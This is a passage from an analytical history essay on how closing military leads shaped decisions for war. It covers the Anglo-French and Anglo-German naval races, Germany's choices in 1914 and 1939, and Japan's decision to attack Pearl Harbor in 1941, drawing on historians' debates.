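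The outcome still looked uncertain in March 1909. The Spectator (1909) reported that Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, had told Parliament that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building. Germany had ordered four ships ahead of schedule, and according to The Spectator, the fear was that it would have 17 dreadnoughts in April 1912 instead of 13. In July the British government decided to complete four extra ships by March 1912. By the count above, Germany did not have its seventeenth until 1913. Somerset could delay his orders because he knew what France was building, but McKenna lacked that knowledge about Germany and ordered more ships.

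### Fisher and the "Copenhagen" proposal

In 1807 Britain attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and seized the Danish fleet so that France could not use it. Admiral Sir John Fisher (1919) recalls in *Memories* that by March 1908, when he was the professional head of the Royal Navy, he had urged King Edward VII in a secret conversation to "Copenhagen" the German fleet at Kiel.

Fisher argued for preventive war. He was sure Britain would eventually have to fight Germany, because he thought Germany could not expand its trade without war, and he wanted to fight before Germany grew too strong. Germany had no dreadnoughts and hardly any submarines. It would have to widen the Kiel Canal and dredge its harbours before it could use dreadnoughts, and the deeper water would let British battleships in too.

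He also exaggerated the lead. In his memoirs he claimed that Britain had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle in May 1907, when it had completed only one. In a letter to the king later that year, he counted ten ships "built and building", including battlecruisers. The memoirs counted ships under construction as ready, either because he misremembered or because he wanted to be proved right about the war.

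Nobody in power took up the plan. Fisher writes that even hinting at it caused exasperation, and he regretted that Britain had no Pitt or Bismarck to give the order. He had suggested something similar in 1904, before Dreadnought existed. By one journalist's account, the king replied, "My God Fisher, you must be mad." Lord Selborne, the navy minister at the time, told the prime minister that Fisher had meant it, and took it as proof of his flawed judgement. But the Admiralty's records show no sign that anyone studied such an attack, and Fisher, normally secretive, told the story to a journalist he had only recently met. He may have wanted mainly to frighten the Germans.

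The Germans were afraid of a British attack. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) examines their claim that Britain would strike first, as it had against the Danes. In December 1904, after several British newspapers had called for the destruction of the German fleet, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. Wilhelm summoned his army and navy chiefs, who concluded that in a war with Britain, Germany would have to enter neutral Denmark to keep British ships out of the Baltic.

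The fear may also have restrained Germany. During the 1906 conference on Morocco, Wilhelm ordered his diplomats to accept the French demands. According to one of his senior advisers, he did so because neither the artillery nor the navy was ready for war. The same British threats that may have made Germany more careful in this crisis also led it to plan an attack on a neutral country in the next war.

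### Why the leads did not lead to war

Fast copying alone does not explain the peace, since Fisher wanted to attack before Germany could catch up. Copying mattered in the French case because it kept the lead small, so France never had a large armoured fleet while Britain had none. France had one ironclad in service when its technical lead was greatest. When its sixth entered service, in August 1862, Britain had two, and Britain completed two more within six weeks.

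Industrial capacity explains more, at least for Britain. Lambert reports that Britain deliberately let France build ironclads first because its own shipbuilding industry was much stronger and could outbuild France's if necessary, so Britain had no reason to strike early. After 1906 Britain was the leading power, and it again expected to outbuild its rival. It was about to lose its monopoly of dreadnoughts but not its command of the sea, so waiting did it little harm.

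The same reasoning should have made France more willing to fight, since its position at sea could only weaken as British yards caught up. France's restraint suggests that a shrinking lead is not enough to cause a war when that war would be very damaging and defeat its own purpose. Napoleon wanted Britain as a partner against the existing order in Europe, and attacking Britain would have made that impossible.

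Satisfaction with the existing order cannot explain French restraint, because France wanted to move its frontiers. It better explains British restraint, because Britain already had the largest navy and a world empire and wanted to keep them. That satisfaction made a British attack less likely, but Fisher, a senior admiral, still proposed one because he feared what Germany would do later.

A naval victory would also have had limited value. Friedrich von Holstein, an influential German diplomat, joked in 1905 that the French were realising English ships had no wheels. Sinking the German fleet would not have stopped the German army from marching into France, and Germany could have built more ships afterwards.

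Doubt about untried ships had less effect on decisions about war than one might expect. Much of the recorded doubt about ironclads was British. Palmerston was not convinced in 1859 that they would work, and Somerset kept ordering wooden battleships that year while he tested guns against armour. This doubt delayed the British response, which if anything prolonged the French lead. The French became less confident later. In late 1862 a new British gun shot through a copy of Warrior's armour, and by the end of 1863 it was clear that France's guns could not damage armoured ships. Lambert thinks this helped persuade Napoleon to end the race, but France had begun cutting back two years earlier for lack of money. Dreadnought had never fought a battle, but Fisher did not treat this as a reason to wait.

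### Spending and suspicion

Both leads made the rivals spend more, though ships were only part of the increase. Lambert estimates that Britain spent about £1 million a year on ironclads in the early 1860s, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000. Most of the extra money went on forts and on forces outside Europe, which Palmerston could fund more easily while voters were afraid of France. By 1910, McKenna was asking Parliament for £40.6 million for the navy and calling the total "gigantic" (Hansard 1910).

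Governments on both sides discussed limits on shipbuilding but never agreed on any. Palmerston rejected a treaty with France because it would restrict Britain's freedom of action. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912, but Britain insisted on clear superiority and Tirpitz blocked any deal that conceded it.

Lambert believes that suspicion of Napoleon III's fleet led British ministers to overrate France and underestimate Prussia, which was about to become the stronger power. Bönker does not think the later Anglo-German naval race caused the decision for war in 1914, but he argues that it left the two countries so distrustful that their diplomats had less room to settle other disputes.

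## Germany's closing military advantages in 1914 and 1939

Germany went to war with other great powers twice in twenty-five years, and both times its leaders believed that their military position was about to get worse. In 1914 the army's planners expected Russia to become too strong for them by 1917. In 1937 Adolf Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would decline after 1943–45, and in 1939 he invaded Poland. The expected decline may have been why these leaders went to war, or it may only have affected when they fought a war they already wanted.

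### Germany's advantage in 1914

Germany had France to the west and Russia to the east, and the two were allies. The German army planned to defeat France in about forty days and then send its troops east by rail to fight the Russians, which depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, set out this plan in December 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had left the Russian army very weak. Oliver Stein notes in *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that nobody ever worked out the plan for the war in the east.

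Russia was still slow to deploy its army in 1914. According to 1914-1918-online's *Conditions of the Russian Railroads before the First World War*, Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 railway connections to the Russian border, while Russia had 13 on its side. Russia needed a month or more to bring its troops to the front, at least twice as long as its enemies.

Germany also had more mobile heavy guns than France. In 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914 armament policy*, Eric Dorn Brose counts 400 German 150-millimetre pieces against 104 French 155-millimetre ones, though the German guns had to cover two fronts. Germany had expanded its heavy artillery after the Russo-Japanese War showed how hard it was to attack well-prepared positions. Its battalions had the strongest permanent cadres in Europe, the full-time soldiers around whom reservists formed up. Lambi, in *Epilogue conclusions*,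 adds that German officers had a low opinion of both opponents. They thought the Russian army lacked confidence and that a change in the length of French military service had disrupted French training.

Germany's advantage in 1914 was only partly technological. The German army led in heavy howitzers, but railways, timetables and trained men mattered at least as much, and in other weapons Germany was level or behind. France had the better light field gun. It had adopted quick-firing artillery by 1904, Germany had done so by 1908, and Russia followed soon afterwards. Russia had machine guns before Germany did.

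The Russian threat to this advantage was even less technological, since it came from more men, more railways and guns of a familiar kind. Russia's "Great Programme" of June 1914 would have raised its peacetime army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. It would also have given Russia 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with Germany's 6,004 in 1914. New railways into Russian Poland would bring these forces to the border sooner. German intelligence had noticed Russian mobilisation getting faster since about 1910, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have little prospect of victory.

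Germany could have tried to keep up, since its economy could have supported a larger army. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2017), a forum in which three scholars debate the origins of the war, cites Niall Ferguson's estimate that Germany spent only 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces on the eve of the war. Ferguson thinks it could and should have spent more. But by May 1914 it was clear that parliament would not pay for another increase, because the left opposed more taxes on consumption and the right was still protesting against the new taxes on wealth. Germany's leaders did not believe they could get the money, and that belief was enough to make Germany's decline look irreversible, as Copeland's theory requires.

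### Moltke's calls for war

Helmuth von Moltke, who succeeded Schlieffen in 1906, was the most persistent advocate of an early war. On 8 December 1912, during the First Balkan War, Wilhelm II summoned him and several admirals after learning that Britain would support France if Germany attacked it. Admiral Müller's diary account of the meeting, *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, reports that Moltke called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months to give the navy time to prepare. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready then either, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because its opponents could afford to arm faster.

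The historian Fritz Fischer argued that those at this meeting decided on war and merely postponed it. Almost no historians still accept this, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed that Germany planned the war so far ahead. Müller thought the meeting had achieved almost nothing. He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but proposed no ultimatum to bring it about.

Moltke believed that war would be better sooner than later, but he did not consider every crisis a suitable occasion. In February 1913 he and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, both wrote to Vienna to discourage an attack on Serbia. Moltke told his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad, that a European war was bound to come but that the Slavs had to be the aggressors.

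By the spring of 1914 Moltke was more insistent. In May he told Conrad that any further delay meant "a diminishing of our chances", because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower, according to Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*. On 20 May he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany would cope after that. He saw no alternative to a preventive war. Jagow wrote this down only later, so the wording is uncertain, but it matches what Moltke was telling other people. In early June Moltke remarked, "If only things would finally boil over." Bethmann still rejected provoking a war that month, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*.

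German generals had urged preventive war before 1914. The elder Helmuth von Moltke asked for it in 1875 and 1887, and Bismarck turned him down. Schlieffen asked for it in 1905 and probably lost his post as a result. Russia could hardly have fought at all in 1905, so Germany would have attacked then if a favourable balance were enough to cause war. One difference is that in 1905 nobody could say when Germany's advantage would end, whereas by 1914 Russia had a military programme with a completion date.

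### How much the closing window explains

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever it did to Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilised its army, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on France.

In Copeland's view, Germany's leaders wanted a continental war from the start, as long as Austria-Hungary fought on their side and Russia took the blame. Their second choice was a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia. He points out that Germany held Austria-Hungary back in the winter of 1912–13, when the German military build-up was unfinished, but urged it on in July 1914. He also finds it suspicious that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it could attack. Germany had given Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising and had threatened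 only to mobilise in return. Copeland thinks the sudden declaration was meant to stop Russia from settling with Austria-Hungary at the last moment. When Wilhelm was delighted to hear that same day that France might stay neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

Some of Copeland's other evidence is weaker. On 8 July Bethmann told his secretary that if Russia or France preferred peace, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes "still" to mean that war was the first choice. The word could equally mean that Bethmann saw some benefit whichever way the crisis went.

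Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay Copeland was answering, thinks Germany took a risk and lost. Austria-Hungary was its only dependable ally and seemed to be falling apart, so German leaders wanted it to deal with Serbia quickly. In early July most of them thought Russia would probably stay out, and on 18 July Jagow still hoped to keep the war local. Trachtenberg accepts that Moltke's reasoning had an important influence on policy. He thinks the expectation of decline made German leaders more willing to risk a great war for a smaller aim.

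Copeland and Trachtenberg agree that Germany feared decline but disagree about how that fear affected its decisions. Copeland argues that it gave Germany its reason for war in 1914, and that Germany would have had none without Russia's growth. Trachtenberg argues that Germany aimed to save an ally, and that its decline made it less worried about failure. On Fischer's older view, Germany was seeking world power, and the state of the arms race determined only when it went to war. Trachtenberg objects that Fischer gave no direct evidence that German leaders had this in mind during the crisis.

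*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) quotes Bethmann's 1918 remark that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. This is strong evidence, although by 1918 Bethmann had good reason to shift some of the blame onto the generals. It also fits both Copeland's and Trachtenberg's accounts, because the warning could have led Bethmann either to choose war or to gamble on peace. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* says that German leaders "consciously risked war" to improve a worsening position, and that some of the soldiers wanted war for its own sake. This is also consistent with both accounts, with the soldiers closer to Copeland's and the chancellor closer to Trachtenberg's.

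Explanations based on domestic politics have fared worse. Fischer and other German historians argued that the ruling classes hoped a successful war would hold back socialism, but in June 1914 Bethmann predicted that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might bring down several thrones. By the early 1990s few historians still explained German policy by domestic politics, and Copeland and Trachtenberg both reject that explanation.

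French generals also thought the moment was right, which is a harder problem for the preventive-war reading. Édouard de Castelnau, the second most senior French general, wrote on 30 July that "we would never find a better occasion". In 1912 the French general staff had concluded that a war over Serbia would put Germany and Austria-Hungary at the mercy of France and its allies. The two armies could not both have held the advantage in 1914. Stephen Schuker, the third scholar in the forum, replies that in France and Russia such talk came mostly from soldiers with little political power, and that only the German government acted on it. Copeland adds that the French wanted Russian help in a war they thought was already coming, a different motive from fear of their own decline.

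Russia behaved much as the theory expects of a rising state, at least until the last week before the war. Its build-up would not be complete until 1917 or later, so it had good reason to avoid a great war before then. But it had backed down to Germany over Bosnia in 1909 and was unwilling to do so again. It also could not assure Germany about how it would act once stronger. Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would attack them. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, still finds their fear of an attack reasonable. On 5 August, Moltke told people in Berlin that he knew for certain that Russia, France and Britain had agreed to attack Germany in 1917.

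### Days instead of years

A much shorter advantage mattered in the last week of July 1914. Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* shows that many commanders thought a mobilisation head start of one to three days could affect the whole war. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his government that each day's delay would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. Moltke warned Bethmann in a 29 July memorandum, published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, that Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day.

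Van Evera calculates that a country mobilising in secret could gain two to four days at most, because its rivals noticed the signs within about 6 to 18 hours and responded a day or two later. Some worried about a rival's head start, but Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

The German war plan made each day Russia gained matter more. In 1913 Moltke had abandoned the alternative plan for sending most of the army east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France. He also needed to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège before its defenders were ready. Germany had set aside forty days to defeat France, and every day Russia gained reduced that time. Trachtenberg and Copeland both deny that the timetables took the decision away from the politicians, since negotiations continued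 until the end. But because of the timetables, the politicians' advisers saw delay as damaging.

### Moltke's doubts about victory

Moltke was not confident of winning. In 1905 he had predicted that a war against France alone would be long and exhausting even if Germany won. Studies within the General Staff had concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French army as the plan required. In May 1914 Conrad asked him what he would do if the attack in the west failed and the Russians advanced in the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could. In late July he wrote that the war would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe".

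A state can rationally attack at poor odds if it expects them to get worse. Suppose war does 2 units of damage to Norland, as before, and its chance of winning is 40 per cent this year but will fall to 20 per cent next year. Attacking is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, so Norland attacks although it will probably lose. But if war would do more than 3 units of damage, Norland should wait. Moltke expected an enormously destructive war, so on this reasoning he should have wanted peace.

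His conviction that war was inevitable probably explains why his doubts about whether the army could win did not hold him back. If war was coming anyway, Germany would suffer the losses whatever it did, and could choose only when to fight. He was sure that Germany's advantage was shrinking, though not how large it was.

The army did little to prepare for the long war that Moltke feared. He wanted to stockpile food and ammunition, but the War Ministry assumed that whoever lost the first battles would give up, and it blocked his plans.

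### The Hossbach memorandum

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his war minister, Werner von Blomberg, the heads of the three armed services and the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath. The meeting lasted more than four hours, according to World War II Database's *Hossbach Memorandum*. Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler's military adjutant, wrote an account of the meeting five days later.

According to Hossbach's record, Hitler began by saying that Germany needed more territory, or "living space", for its people and could get it only by force. He treated that as settled and discussed when and how to act. Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, he said. By then its rearmament would be almost complete and its weapons modern, but further delay would make them obsolete. Germany could not keep its "special weapons" secret for ever, and other countries would also have rearmed by 1943–45. He gave reasons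 unrelated to weapons too, such as a possible food crisis and that he and the other Nazi leaders were getting older. If civil strife paralysed France, or France went to war with Italy, he would move against Czechoslovakia and Austria earlier, perhaps in 1938.

Hitler's point about obsolescence is closer to a purely technological argument than anything Moltke said. A country that buys most of its aircraft in 1937 still has many of them in 1941, when a rival that started later is buying better designs. Germany could replace its equipment only by paying for much of its rearmament twice, so its early lead was likely to be short.

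Historians disagree about how seriously to take the Hossbach memorandum. The original is lost, and the surviving text is a copy of a copy. American prosecutors at Nuremberg presented it as evidence of a conspiracy to wage war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961) that Hitler was mostly daydreaming aloud and wanted to persuade his listeners to support more rearmament. The circumstances give Taylor some support. In *A Blueprint for World War?*, Wright and Stafford write that the commanders had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was putting rearmament far behind schedule. Hossbach also noted that the second part of the discussion dealt with armaments, according to the Nuremberg trial transcript on the history website PHDN. History Learning's *The Hossbach Conference of 1937* contrasts Richard Overy, who thinks Hitler was declaring his plans for war,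 with Timothy Mason, who thought he was testing the reactions of the men around him.

Germany also departed from the scheme in March 1938, when it took Austria without waiting for a French civil war or a war between France and Italy. The memorandum is therefore poor evidence of a timetable but better evidence of how Hitler argued about timing. Even if he was exaggerating to impress his commanders, he evidently expected them to be convinced by the argument that Germany's weapons would age and its rivals would catch up.

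### The arms race and the date of the war

By 1939 Germany's rivals were catching up faster than Hitler had predicted. Paul Kennedy gives aircraft production figures in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

| Year | Germany | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 3,183 | 1,140 | 785 |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 1,877 | 890 |
| 1937 | 5,606 | 2,153 | 743 |
| 1938 | 5,235 | 2,827 | 1,382 |
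| 1939 | 8,295 | 7,940 | 3,163 |

In 1937 Germany built almost twice as many aircraft as Britain and France together, but in 1939 Britain and France built about a third more than Germany. They also had more room to expand, because Kennedy estimates that in 1937 Germany spent 23.5 per cent of its national income on defence, compared with 9.1 per cent for France and 5.7 per cent for Britain. The aircraft totals count trainers and bombers alike and exclude the large force Germany had already built, so they are a better guide to how fast the balance was changing than to who was stronger in September 1939.

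Adam Tooze concludes in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler had nothing to gain by delaying war in 1939. Germany had started rearming early, but it was running short of steel and of the foreign currency it needed for raw materials, so it had to cut its arms plans just as Britain and France were increasing theirs. In May 1939 Georg Thomas, the armed forces' chief economic planner, warned that the Western powers would outspend Germany. The pact with the Soviet Union that August made the timing even better for Germany, because it spared Germany a war on two fronts and gave it access to raw materials that a British blockade could not cut off.

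Hitler himself made a similar argument on 22 August 1939, when he told his generals that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years and that they had to act. He also said that the British and French leaders were weak and that his own life might end at any time. Several versions of the speech survive, and their wording differs.

In January 1939, however, Hitler approved a programme to build a large battle fleet by the mid-1940s, which makes little sense if he expected to fight Britain that year. Overy argues that he meant to fight a limited war against Poland and thought Britain and France would back down, as they had over Czechoslovakia in 1938. If so, fear of falling behind them may have mattered less than his belief that they would not fight. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who thinks time is short may be more willing to bet that his opponents are bluffing.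 But Overy's account makes it harder to see the invasion of Poland in September 1939 as a deliberate decision to fight Britain and France before they caught up.

Hitler wanted a war of conquest before Germany had any military lead to lose. In *Mein Kampf*, written in the 1920s, he called for the conquest of land in eastern Europe, at a time when the Versailles treaty limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men without tanks or military aircraft. He later built up the armed forces to fight that war. Tooze gives ideology a role alongside the arms race, arguing that Hitler saw British and American opposition as the work of a Jewish conspiracy, which made a future clash with the Western powers look certain. The arms race helps to explain why Hitler fought in 1939 instead of 1943. With a longer lead, he would probably have fought later, whereas Copeland's reading of 1914 implies that a longer lead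 might have kept Germany from fighting at all.

Hitler also did much to shorten Germany's lead himself. In 1914 the German generals feared a Russian military programme that they could not stop. In the late 1930s Britain and France were rearming largely because Germany had, and they sped up after Germany used its advantage to occupy Prague in March 1939.

### The generals who thought Germany unready

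At the meeting in November 1937, Blomberg and Werner von Fritsch, the head of the army, warned Hitler that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. They said that even if France were fighting Italy, it could put stronger forces than Germany's on the German border. Blomberg also pointed to the strength of the Czech fortifications, and Neurath doubted that a war between Italy and the Western powers was near. All three men had lost their posts by early February 1938. Scandals, one of them based on a false accusation, brought down Blomberg and Fritsch, and historians disagree about whether Hitler had been looking for an excuse to remove them. Their departure left Hitler with fewer people around him who would question his estimates. Schub's argument suggests that removing a sceptical foreign minister such as Neurath is a likely way for a government to become overconfident.

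Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's general staff, resigned in August 1938 after arguing that an attack on Czechoslovakia would lead to a war with Britain and France that Germany would lose. When Britain declared war in September 1939, Erich Raeder, head of the navy, wrote that his surface forces could do little more than show that they knew how to die gallantly.

These men had good reason to doubt. Germany started the war with roughly 3,000 tanks, but only about 300 were its newer medium models, and most of the rest were light tanks with small guns or only machine guns. French tanks were generally better armoured. Germany was ahead mainly in its number of modern aircraft, its training and how it combined tanks with other forces, so in 1939 too its lead was only partly technological.

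According to Hossbach's account, Hitler said that nobody knew what the situation would be in 1943–45, and that "One thing only was certain, that we could not wait longer." Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had reasoned in much the same way when he pressed for war in 1914, but the civilians had hesitated. In the late 1930s Hitler was the one pressing for war, and many of the soldiers were hesitant.

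The disagreement continued after Germany conquered Poland. Hitler wanted to attack in the west in November 1939 because he thought time favoured Britain and France, but his army commanders thought their troops were not ready. Bad weather and other problems delayed the attack until May 1940. France then fell in six weeks, which few of the doubters had expected. Britain fought on, and that year it built about 15,000 aircraft, compared with about 10,000 in Germany.

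## Japan in 1941: attacking despite doubt about victory

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Japan's leaders knew that the United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. Hitler may have thought in 1939 that Britain and France would back down, whereas the Japanese government expected the United States to fight for years and could not say how Japan would win.

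### Japan's advantages in the Pacific

Japan had the strongest carrier force in the world. Its navy had begun to operate its large carriers together, and six of them sailed for Hawaii, while American carriers usually operated singly. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) counts ten Japanese carriers in the Pacific against three American ones. The Zero fighter flew further and turned more tightly than American carrier fighters, partly because its designers had left out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. The Type 93 torpedo, which ran on pure oxygen, travelled about 20 kilometres at its fastest setting, more than three times as far as the torpedoes on American destroyers. The US Navy did not know its range, so the torpedo gave Japan no advantage in negotiations, although it did in battle.

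Japan's naval leaders did not think they had a technological lead. According to *Evolution of Aircraft Carriers*, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, said in 1945 that his navy had learned the importance of carriers mainly from the Americans and was always trying to catch up with them. In 1941 he relied more on numerical strength. Japan had about 70 per cent of America's naval tonnage, or 75 per cent counting only ships fit for action, and the United States kept about 40 per cent of its strength in the Atlantic. Using the 75 per cent figure, Japan's fleet was a quarter stronger than the American forces in the Pacific.

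Japanese planners had long believed that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a defensive war. They planned to weaken the American fleet with submarines and light forces as it crossed the Pacific, then destroy it in one great battle. Even this was optimistic, since *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* reports that the Japanese rehearsed the ambush many times in war games and never found the American fleet quickly and precisely enough to make it work.

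### A lead with a known end

In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which provided for a 70 per cent increase in American naval tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers. Large warships took about three years to build, so Japanese planners could estimate when the new fleet would arrive. The table gives their forecasts. The tonnage shares for 1941 and 1942 come from Record, and the rest come from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a series that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war.

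| Year | Japan's naval tonnage as a share of America's | Aircraft for Japan's navy | American aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | | |
| 1942 | 65% | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | more than 100,000 |

Japan's army expected to receive about as many aircraft as its navy, but the navy thought army pilots and planes were almost useless over the sea. The 50 per cent figure for 1943 was the navy's most optimistic estimate. At the end of 1941, the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000.

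Like Norland with its reliable spy, Japan knew roughly when it would lose its lead, but it did not know whether victories in the first year could end the war.

### The embargo and the oil stocks

In July 1941 Japan sent troops into southern French Indochina, from which it could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, at least three quarters of it from the United States. Record finds that Roosevelt meant to go on selling some oil, because he thought a complete embargo might drive Japan to seize the Indies. But officials in the State and Treasury departments refused all the licences and payments Japan needed, and Roosevelt did not overrule them when he learned in August that sales had stopped.

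Estimates of how long Japan's fuel stocks would last varied widely. In September, Teiichi Suzuki warned in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. Record puts the stocks at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. The estimates may differ partly because they counted different supplies. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) estimated that some fuels would last only weeks, but it left out supplies the armed forces already held.

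*Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* describes a conference on 30 October that produced the clearest figures. Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil at home. If it went to war in December and captured the southern oilfields, it expected to obtain 850,000 tons in the first year and 2.6 million in the second. It would then have 2.55 million tons left after one year and 150,000 after two. These figures imply that Japan would burn 6.7 million tons in the first year and 5 million in the second. At those rates, it could fight for about sixteen months without the southern oil, and even with that oil it would have only eleven days' supply left after two years. If it waited until March 1942 to attack, it would run short by the middle of the second year of war.

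### The conferences of September to December 1941

The ministers and the army and navy chiefs argued over policy at liaison conferences, then presented their decisions to Emperor Hirohito at imperial conferences. Nobutaka Ike published translations of the records in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

At the imperial conference of 6 September, the government decided to prepare for war while continuing to negotiate, and to commit to war if the talks showed little promise by early October. Nagano, in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, admitted that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. Even if Japan won the great naval battle, he expected the Americans to keep fighting, drawing on their superior industry. He also said that stocks of oil and other supplies were shrinking daily, and that American preparations would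 be hard to oppose by the second half of 1942. He advised the government to avoid war if possible, but not to drift into fighting later under much worse conditions.

Record also quotes Nagano as saying that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and should therefore fight. This remark does not appear in the translated text of his 6 September speech, where he argues about timing and supplies. His case there for acting early does not depend on preferring an honourable defeat.

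By 24 September the two chiefs of staff wanted a final decision no later than 15 October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe met four of his ministers at a private house on 12 October, where he and his foreign minister suggested withdrawing troops from China. According to JACAR, the Japanese national archive's digital collection, War Minister Hideki Tojo strongly opposed this. Konoe resigned a few days later and Tojo replaced him.

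Tojo's government dropped the deadline and reopened the question. From 23 to 30 October the liaison conference considered, among other things, whether to wait until March. Its *Conclusions Reached After Study* judged March better on diplomatic grounds, since Germany would by then have weakened the Soviet Union further and tied down more British forces. But the military planners thought delay would make an offensive impossible. The Allies were adding about 4,000 soldiers a month in the Philippines and Malaya, and from spring the Soviet Union would find it easier to attack in the north. The conference settled on early December at the latest.

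The navy was confident only about the first part of the war. On 1 November Shigetaro Shimada, the navy minister, rated Japan's chances as very good in the opening campaign and in a battle with the American fleet. But he thought that if the war went into a third year, shortages would make it hard to have any confidence in victory. He also saw great risks in negotiating, because if the talks failed, Japan would have to fight later at a disadvantage. Three days later Nagano said it was difficult to tell whether Japan would have a chance of winning several years into the war.

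The imperial conference of 5 November approved an attack in early December unless negotiations succeeded first. Tojo warned that "two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use", and feared Japan would become a third-class nation if it did nothing. Suzuki was more hopeful than he had been in September, and said Japan could sustain a long war with the resources of the south. This optimism rested partly on an estimate of shipping losses that proved much too low.

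On 26 November the United States demanded that Japan leave China and Indochina. Japan's leaders met on 1 December before Emperor Hirohito, who said nothing. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, asked whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had taken in 1931. The foreign minister believed it did but was not sure. Hara then said that Japan would certainly win the first phase of a war but would find a long war extremely difficult. He agreed to war because he saw no alternative.

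Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the main fleet and planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had been more pessimistic than any of them. In autumn 1940 he told Konoe that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. About two months before the attack he wrote that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success.

### Why they attacked anyway

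Scott Sagan argues in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that calling the decision irrational is misleading. He finds in the records a long, agonised debate between "two repugnant alternatives". If the leaders did nothing, they expected to lose first their oil, then their ability to fight, and finally their empire. War was a bad gamble, but they thought the alternative was certain decline or submission. In terms of Norland's choice, the value of waiting had fallen so low that they accepted poor odds in war.

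Japan's leaders did not think concessions would solve their problem, because they did not trust the United States to stop at the first ones. A document that the war and navy ministries prepared for the September conference predicted that the Americans would demand more and more as they grew stronger. As a declining state, Japan faced the commitment problem. The United States might have restored trade in exchange for a Japanese withdrawal, but it could not have bound itself to leave Japan alone in 1944.

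Uncertainty about how a long war would end even helped the case for attacking. The ministries thought it almost impossible to make the United States surrender, but they could not rule out a change in American opinion, perhaps after a German defeat of Britain. Some officers also believed that Americans lacked the unity and endurance for a hard war. Nobody could disprove these hopes in advance, whereas the oil and shipbuilding forecasts were discouraging. The Soviet army began its counter-attack outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor, and Japan's assumption of a German victory was soon out of date.

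Japan's leaders were also too sure that attacking only the British and Dutch colonies would bring the United States into the war. In August the army had favoured a plan that left the Philippines until last, to delay war with the United States. The October study concluded that Japan could not keep the Americans out, and that American forces in the Philippines would threaten the flank of the advance. Roosevelt did privately promise Britain, a few days before Pearl Harbor, that the United States would fight. But he needed Congress to declare war, and in August the House of Representatives had extended military conscription by a single vote. Record thinks Japan wasted a good chance of avoiding war with the United States.

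The division of responsibility between the army and navy made it harder for doubts to stop the war. The army considered a war with the United States the navy's responsibility and saw no reason to object unless the navy said plainly that it could not win. The navy never said this. Nagano and Shimada said that the navy could win the opening battles but that they could not guarantee what would happen later, which allowed the planning to continue.

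In 1941 Japan's leaders doubted that they could turn a military lead into political victory, and they told the emperor so. This doubt, which had seemed the most reliable restraint on force, did not stop them from attacking, because they expected to lose what they most valued if they kept the peace.

### Whether the embargo and China mattered more than the naval ratio

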